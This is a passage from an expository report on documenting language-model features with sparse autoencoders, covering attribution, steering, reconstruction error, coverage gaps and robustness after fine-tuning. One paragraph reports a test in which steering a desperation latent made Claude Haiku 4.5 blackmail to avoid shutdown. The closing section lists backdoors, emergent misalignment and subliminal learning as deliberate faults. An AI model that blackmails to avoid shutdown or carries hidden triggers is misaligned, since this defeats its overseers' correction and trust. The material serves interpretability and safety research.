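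Ladner and Althoff think the model itself may be the cause. Its next-token prediction changed for 21% of the rewordings that replaced one word with a synonym. If the network processes the new sentence differently, its latents should change, and a catalogue that reported the change would be correct. A fairer test of labels would use real sentences and count only rewordings that don't change the model's prediction.

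### A testable firing condition

A firing condition for the football latent could read, with invented figures: "Latent 10455 scores above 5 on at least 90% of tokens that name a scoring play in American football. At least 90% of the tokens on which it scores above 5 name such a play. Both conditions hold in news reports, online forums and novels. Goals in soccer do not count."

An inspector can check both halves without reading thousands of tokens on which the latent doesn't fire. For the first, the inspector collects 200 tokens that fit the description, without looking at the latent, and then counts how many make it fire. A keyword search could supply some of these tokens, and a language model could write others, as in the sensitivity test. For the second, the inspector samples 200 tokens on which the latent fires and counts how many fit the description. With 200 examples, a measured rate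 of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Repeating the test with a fresh sample would show whether the result holds.

The condition should also list known exceptions. If a separate latent for "field goal" had absorbed those cases, the entry would have to name it, and the inspector would test the two together. The effect field would still be blank, because labels drawn from firing contexts are only correlational (Liu and Deng, 2026, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*).

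## Whether an entry can say what a feature does

An inspector can check a firing condition by watching the network run. Filling in the effect field requires working out how the output would change if the unit's score were different. Attribution estimates this from the network's gradients, without altering the network. Intervention changes the score and compares the outputs.

### Integrated gradients

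Researchers first used attribution on inputs, such as the pixels of a picture. The simplest score is the gradient, which is how fast the output rises as one input rises. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example of how it can mislead:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If x is 2, resetting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient at 2 is 0, however, because a small change in x there has no effect, so x looks irrelevant. TCAV also relies on gradients, so it can miss the same kind of effect.

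Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input. The baseline, such as a black image, represents the absence of information.

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x

| Score for x = 2, baseline 0 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope at 2 | 0 |
| Ablation | f(2) − f(0) | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 × average slope of 0.5 | 1 |

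Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method by axioms, which are properties that they think any attribution should have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a score other than zero. A feature on which the output never depends gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that always give the same outputs get the same scores.
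- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.
- Symmetry: interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores.

Among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the one that uses a straight line always satisfies symmetry. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such uniqueness results still depend on assumptions, because they fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

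A two-input example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. A rival method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives each of them 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Ablation gives each input a score of 1, because resetting either to 0 removes the whole output. Someone who read "attribution 0" in an entry for x₂ might wrongly conclude that setting x₂ to 0 would not change the output.

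### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden units. As the input moves along the line from the baseline, a hidden unit's output y changes too, and conductance adds up the effect of those changes on the final output:

conductance of y = ∫ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that conductance is equivalent to integrated gradients along the path that the hidden layer takes as α increases. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the change in the output. If x in the one-input example is a hidden unit that rises steadily from 0 to 2, its conductance is 1, the same as its ablation effect.

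Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several importance scores with ablation on 100 photographs. They switched off high-scoring filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across a picture) in an image classifier, one at a time, and measured the drop in the network's score for its answer. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with this drop, and the gradient multiplied by the activation had one of 0.92. However, they point out that switching off single filters is much like measuring a gradient, which favours the gradient-based score.

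Among these filters, activation alone had a correlation of only 0.07 with how much the answer depended on the filter. Most catalogue labels come from the passages where a unit fires most strongly, so this weak correlation is a serious problem for using the labels to describe effects.

### Tests that attribution failed

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran "sanity checks" on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels an attribution method scores as important. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that some methods produced much the same map. A map that barely changes when the learned weights are replaced can't be explaining what the network learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence that a method can produce compelling structure with only a weak connection to the model's computation.

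A score that passes that check may still not reliably predict what happens when somebody changes a feature. Consider three one-input functions that all equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. Near x = 2, one is flat, one is rising and one is falling. Completeness requires a score of 1 in all three cases, so a user can't infer from the score whether raising x would raise the output.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general version. It covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, and applies to models as flexible as ordinary neural networks. Without further assumptions, someone who uses only the scores can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the output responds to changes near a given input. A positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature raises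 the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. The paper gives the example of clinical trial researchers who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

Despite the theorem, attribution works for linear models, and the gradient correctly predicts the effect of an infinitesimal change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times with the feature altered. The theorem is about input features, but the three-function example also holds if x is a hidden unit. An entry could therefore include a conductance score as a share of the output relative to a baseline, but not as a prediction of what adjusting the unit will do.

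### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, apply attribution to the latents of a transcoder. They trace an answer back through several layers instead of scoring each latent separately. The researchers run one prompt and hold fixed where the model's attention goes. The direct influence of one latent on another is then a simple product:

influence = score of the earlier latent × strength of the connection

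For example, an earlier latent with a score of 3 and a connection of 0.4 adds 1.2 to the later latent's input. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas and then to the answer, "Austin". The team checked this by replacing the Texas latents with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

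Such a graph describes an effect better than a list of scores does, because it shows the intermediate steps and predicts the result of an intervention. But Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reported insight that the team judged satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, because the method holds attention fixed. Since each graph covers a single prompt, a catalogue entry would have to combine many of them.

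### Switching a latent off and turning it up

The same formula describes both ablation and steering with a latent:

new activation = x + (α − z) × d

Here x is the activation, z is the latent's current score, d is its direction and α is the score the researcher wants. Setting α to zero ablates the latent, and setting it to a high or negative value steers with the latent. In the earlier two-neuron example, the code latent had direction (0.6, 0.8) and scored 2 on the activation (1.2, 1.6). Ablating it gives (0, 0), and raising its score to 5 gives (3, 4).

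Ablating an important unit can have only a small effect, because later parts of the model may partly compensate for the loss. Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite work in which the amount of compensation varied with the input. A large effect can also be misleading. When researchers briefly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down at once, partly because the silencing disrupts other circuits, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover.

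Steering can at least test a label directly, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* did with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Turning up a coffee latent in layer 18 worked as intended and changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Another latent, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but fired on the letters "coff". When the researchers suppressed it on a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead of a coffin, so the latent's effect matched what it fired on and the label was wrong about both.

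Other effects changed with the strength of the steering:

| Label | Steering strength | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0 | Favourite sport is baseball |
| Tennis | 1 | Favourite sport is soccer |
| Tennis | 2 | Favourite sport is tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 5 | Favourite drink is coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 6 | Hot tea, then coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 8 | Hot tea, with grammar starting to fail |

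An entry that reads only "raises talk of tennis" would be wrong at a steering strength of 1. The cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often steering goes wrong. The team also sampled the model's output with one fixed random seed, so the switch to soccer could be an accident of that seed. An effect field needs to include both the strength and results from repeated samples.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

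*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of steering methods. It tested Gemma 2 models on 500 concepts at each of four layers, using concepts from Neuronpedia's labels. For detection, each method had to separate texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't. For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2: how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

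| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
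| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model worked best for steering, which counts against SAEs as a means of control. For documentation, the more important finding is how little the detection and steering scores agree. A direction can be an excellent sign that a concept is present but a poor way to produce it. The probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst at steering, and choosing a latent that detected the concept much better did not improve steering at all.

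In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) explain part of this by giving each latent two scores. Both use the 20 words that the latent's direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among those words. For the output score, they increase the latent's activation on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how likely those words become.

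One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Turning it up enough to have any effect made the model repeat "school" over and over. A latent in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Few latents scored high on both measures. High input scores were mostly in early layers, and high output scores were mostly in late ones.

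With only latents that had an output score of at least 0.1, steering scored 0.546 on AxBench at layer 20 of the 9B model and 0.470 at layer 31. The reported two- to threefold improvement is relative to the original AxBench results. A rerun without the filter in the same paper scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering raised the scores by about 86% and 21%. The filtered averages also leave out the latents that failed the filter, while the other methods' averages cover all the concepts. The output score is useful in the effect field, but filtering by it doesn't make the whole dictionary good for steering.

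In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got good steering results by changing the labels. They matched latents to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several forums, steering with these latents worked about as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so some of the gain probably came from using simpler concepts.

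Steering worked nearly as well when they left out the output score and chose latents only by where those latents fired. This is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' claim that firing is a poor guide to which latents steer well. For popular topics such as baseball, the latents that fire on the topic may usually also steer the model towards it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports Arad and colleagues, finding across several methods and tasks that the latents whose firing best tracks a behaviour aren't the best for steering it.

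### Reading effects from the weights

Liu and Deng describe latents without running any text through the model. They find the words that a latent reads by comparing its encoder weights with the model's embedding of each input word. They find the words that the latent writes in much the same way as Neuronpedia finds its lists of promoted words.

In Llama 3.1 8B, many latents in early layers read a clear set of related words, while many in late layers write one. In the Gemma 2 models, an average of about a quarter of latents per layer wrote a coherent set of words. That share depends on thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but it suggests that a list of words can't describe what most latents do.

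Some of the others affect attention. They can change which earlier words the next layer attends to, or make later words attend more to their own position, without favouring any particular word in the output. When Liu and Deng ablated latents that their method had flagged for changing what a position attends to, the relevant attention changed at least 43 times as much as it did for similar latents without that role, taking the median in each test. If the effect field allowed only words, it would be blank for these latents.

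They also checked the word predictions by ablation. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing a latent changed the score of its top word more than removing a matched control did. The typical change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. This strongly confirms that the weights predict a real effect. But they tested each latent on the prompt where it fired most strongly, so the effect on ordinary text could be much smaller.

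### Two latents for green

A latent's promoted words can also fail to show what it does, because much of its effect passes through other latents. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers described two latents that both fire on the word "green" and in related contexts. The two had similar top passages, promoted similar words, and fired on the same token of the question "What is the color of grass?" Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

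The researchers then looked at the later latents that each one connects to, giving more weight to pairs that tend to fire together. Latent A fed latents for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, while latent B fed latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The researchers therefore tried a different test for latent A, suppressing it on the question "What is the hex value of green?" The answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

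To see whether such connections help in general, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. Only one latent in each group changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The error was:

error = (rank given to the right latent − 1) / (number of latents − 1)

Ranking the right latent second out of four gives an error of 0.33, and random ranking would average 0.5.

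| Information about each latent | Average error |
|---|---|
| Top passages | 0.457 |
| Top passages and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top passages and later latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than chance with only the top passages, which are the basis of most labels. The connections helped, but an average error of 0.355 is still high, and ten groups are too few for a precise estimate. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

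The same difference can matter for safety. The team studied several latents related to desperation in a test where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognised the test and refused. Turning up one of the latents made it blackmail, but turning up any of the others did not. That latent connected to latents for acting on desperation, while the others connected to latents for discussing it. Someone choosing which latent to monitor by its label could easily have picked the wrong one.

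### What the effect field should contain

The "John" neuron needed separate fields for firing and effect because it fires on unrelated topics but adds the same name. The two green latents also need separate fields, because they fire on the same word but have different effects.

The effect field also has to include the context, because suppressing latent A changes the answer to one colour question but not another. An entry could read: "On the prompt 'What is the hex value of green?', suppressing this latent changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF. On 'What is the color of grass?', it leaves the answer unchanged." The entry would also have to give the exact strength of the suppression and the model's sampling settings so that another inspector could repeat the test.

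Two prompts are enough to show that the effect depends on context, but not to set a tolerance. To set one, the inspector would need to suppress the latent on a set of hex-code questions, measure the share of answers that change, and repeat the test with a matched control latent. With invented numbers, the requirement might be that suppressing the latent changes at least 80% of 200 hex-code answers but no more than 5% of answers to ordinary colour questions, and that suppressing the control changes no more than 5% of the hex-code answers.

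## How much of the network a catalogue leaves out

Even if every entry in a catalogue were accurate, the catalogue would not cover the whole network. No latent accounts for the part of each activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Some features occur too rarely to get a latent. Some of what a network computes doesn't break down into single directions, so no list of directions, however long, can describe it.

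### Reconstruction error

Researchers usually score an SAE, like a natural language autoencoder, by the fraction of variance it explains, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The remainder, the share unexplained, can be tiny when a lot is missing. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lies along a single direction. The cause is a few huge values that appear at certain tokens and can be nearly the same whatever the input. An SAE that rebuilds this one direction scores well even if it does badly on everything else. If w is the direction's share of the variance, and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then:

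share unexplained elsewhere ≈ reported share unexplained / (1 − w)

If the dominant direction holds 99% of the variance and an SAE reportedly leaves 0.3% of the total unexplained, the SAE has missed 30% of the variance outside that direction. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The distortion is much smaller in Gemma Scope 2, where the share of variance missed outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the reported share.

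The dominant direction also creates exceptions to the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents have little influence. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another training run, because each run rebuilt the dominant direction from a different set of latents. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 reappeared in the affected models.

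A component's share of the variance is also a poor measure of its effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe a Jacobian lens experiment in which researchers split the vector for a concept into a part built from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's lens part put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. An SAE could therefore explain over 90% of the variance in such a vector and still miss most of what affects the answer.

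### What a small rise in loss can mean

A more direct test is to run the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation and measure how much worse it predicts text. Many papers convert the result into a percentage:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with activation set to zero − original loss)

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

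Both figures can be true because setting a whole layer to zero wrecks the model, and because loss falls very slowly as training compute grows. The paper doesn't give the losses themselves, but these invented ones fit both figures:

| Model | Loss | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| With the SAE | 2.18 | 98.2% | 10% |
| With a worse SAE | 2.38 | 96.2% | 1% |
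| Layer set to zero | 12.00 | 0% | Not meaningful |

The table assumes that each tenfold cut in compute multiplies the loss by 1.09. To convert a measured loss, an engineer needs this curve for the model family:

share of compute = (original loss / loss with SAE)^(1/α)

Here α is the slope of the curve, 0.0374 in this example. The SAE's loss gives (2.00/2.18)^26.7, or about 0.1. On the same invented curve, the 2.9% rise in loss that Goodfire accepted when it set weak neurons to zero would equal losing slightly more than half of the training compute.

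The conversion measures how much worse the predictions become, not which features are missing, so it doesn't mean that 90% of GPT-4's features were missing from the dictionary. The damage may be spread thinly over many features. The conversion also covers only one SAE at one layer. Still, it gives a better figure to put at the front of a catalogue than 98.2%, which could lead a reviewer to think that almost nothing was missing.

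### What the error contains

Researchers call the part of an activation that an SAE fails to rebuild "dark matter". If it were random noise, a catalogue could safely ignore it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether it is random by trying to predict the error from the original activation with a linear formula, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

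The formula predicted the size of the error well, accounting for 70% to 95% of its variation in most layers and models. It predicted the error vector less well, with scores from 15% to 72%. Engels and colleagues summarise this as predicting about half of the error. Shi and colleagues caution that the score is an average over the activation's coordinates, so it isn't necessarily a share of the total error. Large SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

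The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contains features a larger dictionary would learn. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size when the number of active latents was fixed, and a better method of choosing which latents to activate barely reduced it. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its target less accurately and had latents that were harder to interpret. Both parts still affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part isn't harmless noise.

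For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve as:

share unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

The curve gives 31% unexplained for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%, however large the dictionary. That floor is an extrapolation, and a different kind of SAE might have a lower one, but the curve is a good reason not to expect that adding latents alone will complete the catalogue.

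The gap also affects explanations of particular answers. Anthropic's attribution graphs include "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder did not reproduce. In an 18-layer model with 10 million latents, 39% of the influence on the output, weighted by strength, passed through these nodes. A reviewer can see from such a graph that something unexplained affected the answer, but not what it was.

### Features too rare for a latent

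Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, checked whether their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet covered whole families of concepts. The model could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them. For each borough, the researchers gave the model prompts that mentioned it, took the five most active latents, and had a person judge whether any of the latents' labels specifically indicated that borough. They found such latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

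The missing concepts were mostly the rare ones. The team took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared whether each concept had its own latent with how often its name appeared in text. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent if it appeared slightly less often than once in N tokens, where N is the number of live latents, meaning those that ever fire. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were live, so the threshold was a little rarer than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary must have about a billion live latents for an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If the rule also holds for Gemma Scope 2, its dictionaries of 262,000 latents will usually have no latent for a concept that appears once in a million tokens.

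Several latents can together represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but a reviewer searching the labels for "New York City" would find nothing. The team also could not tell whether the threshold for getting a latent depends on the model's training text or the SAE's, because the two were so similar. If it depends on the SAE's, engineers could add text about a known hazard until the concept was common enough to get a latent, but that wouldn't help with hazards nobody had thought of.

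Later work suggests that the rule may be optimistic. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a decision about where to put each extra latent:

benefit of an extra latent = how often the feature occurs × how much the latent reduces its loss

Suppose a circular feature, such as the time of day, occurs at 10% of tokens, and one more latent reduces its loss by only 0.001. Averaged over all tokens, the loss falls by 0.0001. A latent for a feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would reduce the average loss by only 0.00001, even if it cut that feature's loss from 1 to 0. Training would therefore add another latent for the circular feature before adding one for the rare feature. In a simulation with one such circular feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

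Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When the points in their artificial data varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, extra latents soon stopped helping, and the problem went away.

Other tests also found that dictionaries recover common features better than rare ones. Shi and colleagues describe one by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who packed 3,200 artificial features into 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature. When a few features were much more common than the rest, two standard designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. Another design recovered 43%. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that, on photographs of birds, latents matched rare concepts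 less well than common ones. None of the four pictures retrieved for "purple underparts" showed a bird with them.

Larger models are harder to catalogue. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

### Features with several dimensions

An SAE may reconstruct a feature accurately and still give it no entry in the catalogue. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that vary continuously in Llama 3.1 8B. Days of the week formed a loop, and colours formed a curved surface on which hue and lightness varied. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's answer probabilities changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

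They describe three ways for an SAE to represent such a shape. A few latents can span it and fire together everywhere on it, which would suit a catalogue best. Many latents can each cover a small patch. Many redundant latents can also fire at once, some for narrow patches and some for broad ones. The SAEs for Llama mostly used this third way, with far more latents than the shapes had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents for the final digit and others for the decade. Each latent could have an accurate label, but no entry would show that the model arranges years along a curve.

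A catalogue could add an entry for each group of latents if somebody found the groups. Comparing which latents tended to fire together or separately distinguished colours, days and temperatures, while comparing the latents' directions was not enough to do so.

The geometry can still be misleading. Shi and colleagues note that GPT-2's representations of days and months form clean circles, but the model answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. They also cite a rival explanation, in which compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features produces a similar circle. A catalogue entry for a shape therefore needs the same evidence from interventions as an entry for a direction.

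### Computation in attention

Attention is the part of a language model that moves information from one token to another. Suppose a text mentions "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr" again. To predict "Dursley", the model can look back for the token that followed the first "Mr". This takes a "this token is Mr" feature at the second "Mr" and a "the previous token was Mr" feature at "Dursley". Separate catalogue entries could describe both features correctly but leave out that together they make the model look back.

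An attention head, one of the units that does this, gives each earlier token a score. Ignoring reconstruction error and constant terms, the score is a sum over pairs of latents:

attention score = sum of (score of latent a now × score of latent b earlier × strength of the pair)

An attention head's weights set how strongly each pair of latents interacts. If either latent is inactive, the pair contributes nothing. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 268 million pairs per head, so listing them all is infeasible, although most may not matter.

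Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add these pairs to attribution graphs, which had previously treated attention as fixed. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns them into rules, such as one that makes an output more likely when one feature follows another. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for small subspaces in which the two positions must match.

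These methods give a catalogue something to record, but they also have gaps. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention into many simpler units and reports that most of them were inactive. The method's errors tended to occur on the same tokens as those of an SAE for the same layer, and it cannot find interactions spread over several layers. Anthropic's researchers describe their results in *Progress on Attention* as preliminary.

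Decomposing the weights instead of the activations might cover attention and the neurons together. Shi and colleagues describe a decomposition of a small language model, with about 67 million parameters, that settled at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 live components. That number hardly changed when the researchers halved or quadrupled the number of components allowed. This stability is promising, but nobody has reported it for a large model.

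### Completeness for a named hazard

Whether a list of requirements is complete depends on its stated purpose. The brake engineer doesn't consider the wheel-speed sensor's interface document incomplete for leaving out the alloy of the casing. By that standard, a catalogue could omit most of a network and still be complete for one hazard, much as ten concepts may be nearly enough for grading arthritis.

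In the closest existing test, Karvonen and colleagues trained a network on written records of chess games, then checked whether its SAE latents captured a fixed list of facts about the board. Shi and colleagues report that the test scored the dictionaries on how well single latents detected each fact and how well the most precise latents together could reconstruct the board in new games.

| Method | Single latents | Rebuilding the board |
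|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The probes show that the network held almost all of this information, so the shortfall comes from the dictionaries. Pieces still on their starting squares can also inflate the test score. At an early layer, an SAE scored 0.52 for rebuilding the board, but only 0.01 when the researchers ignored those pieces.

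Detecting a hazard isn't enough, because a unit missing from the catalogue might produce the same behaviour. Suppose a coding model inserts a security flaw on 40% of prompts known to trigger the fault and 2% of ordinary ones (the figures here are invented). Engineers switch off every unit that the catalogue links to the flaw, and the rate on the trigger prompts falls to 6%.

share left out = (6 − 2) / (40 − 2) = 11%

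The catalogue omits units, or parts of the SAE's error, that can still produce about a ninth of the excess flaws. These may include backups that become active only after the main units are turned off. The engineers would also need to check that the model still writes working code, since a model that writes no code would also produce no flaws in it.

The reverse test keeps the listed units and replaces everything else with average values. If the hazard persists at its full rate, the list is sufficient to produce it. Current catalogues would probably do poorly on this test. Shi and colleagues describe work on a far simpler behaviour, subject-verb agreement, in the small model Pythia-70M. About 100 latents and error nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, but the smaller circuits that the researchers interpreted scored only 0.21, where 1 means full reproduction. Removing the error nodes in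 the residual stream severely disrupted the circuit.

Engineers should also search for combinations of supposedly unimportant components that change the output when switched off. In the 67-million-parameter model, this search found combinations that changed the output drastically, even though training had penalised such changes.

Engineers could therefore show that a catalogue is complete for a named hazard, within a stated margin, if they can trigger the hazard on demand. If they switched off the listed units and saw no flaws in the responses to 1,000 trigger prompts, the true flaw rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 0.3%. The result would not cover triggers missing from the test.

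## Whether entries survive a change to the model

A test of whether a catalogue covers a hazard applies only to the version of the model that engineers tested. Engineers handle the same problem with ordinary parts through change control. If a supplier alters a wheel-speed sensor, it issues a new part revision and lists what changed, and engineers rerun the tests that the change could affect. Fine-tuning can slightly change every weight in a network, so engineers could not use a list of changed weights to decide which entries to retest.

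A fine-tuned model starts from the old weights, so an old address or direction may still represent the same feature. A new model usually starts from random weights, in which case neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the old model has no connection with the neuron at that address in the new one, even if the two models have the same layout.

### Reusing the old dictionary

The easiest way to keep a catalogue after fine-tuning is to run the old SAE on the new model's activations. *Gemma Scope* (2024) tested this on responses from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. SAEs trained on the base version increased the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat version did.

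Smaller tests support the same conclusion. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that, in Gemma 2 2B, replacing activations with their reconstruction by an SAE trained on the base model raised the loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. The SAE transferred well, but both increases are large, so it worked about equally badly in both models. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that one SAE on Llama 3.1 8B raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat version. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the SAE suits the chat version better, because the tasks in that test may tolerate errors better.

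Transfer can fail at some depths. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested six layers of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base model worked well on the instruction-tuned version at every tested layer except the deepest. If other models behave the same way, this is a problem for effect fields, because Arad and colleagues found that the latents with the clearest effects on output are mostly in late layers.

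A small rise in loss is also weak evidence about any particular entry. *Gemma Scope* speculates that fine-tuning mostly "re-weights" old features and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. A new feature for refusing requests could matter a lot to a safety reviewer but hardly affect the loss.

Choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error can similarly lead an engineer to pick the one that is worse for the task. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs trained on base models with SAEs trained on fine-tuned ones. The SAEs for the fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error and fewer active latents on average, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text.

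### Old features with new jobs

If fine-tuning re-weights features, an entry's label may survive while its numbers change. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes a method that penalises an image-recognition model during fine-tuning for gaining or losing SAE features. In one case, fine-tuning corrected a wrong answer by strengthening a "pirate ship" feature and weakening a "schooner" feature without removing it. The original SAE explained at least 75% of the variance in the fine-tuned model. Developers can use this kind of training as a form of change control, because it limits how many entries an update will disturb, but it covers only features in the dictionary.

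Fine-tuning can also give an existing direction a new function. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* studies backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The behaviour appears after training on reasoning, but a direction already present in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B partly causes it. Adding that direction to the reasoning model's activations makes the model backtrack. An entry written for the base model could still identify the direction correctly, but its effect field would be out of date.

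Neurons seem to carry over in much the same way. Shone and Dunlap made their neuron-by-neuron comparison on fine-tuned models with deliberate faults of three kinds:

- a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task causes misbehaviour in general
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output

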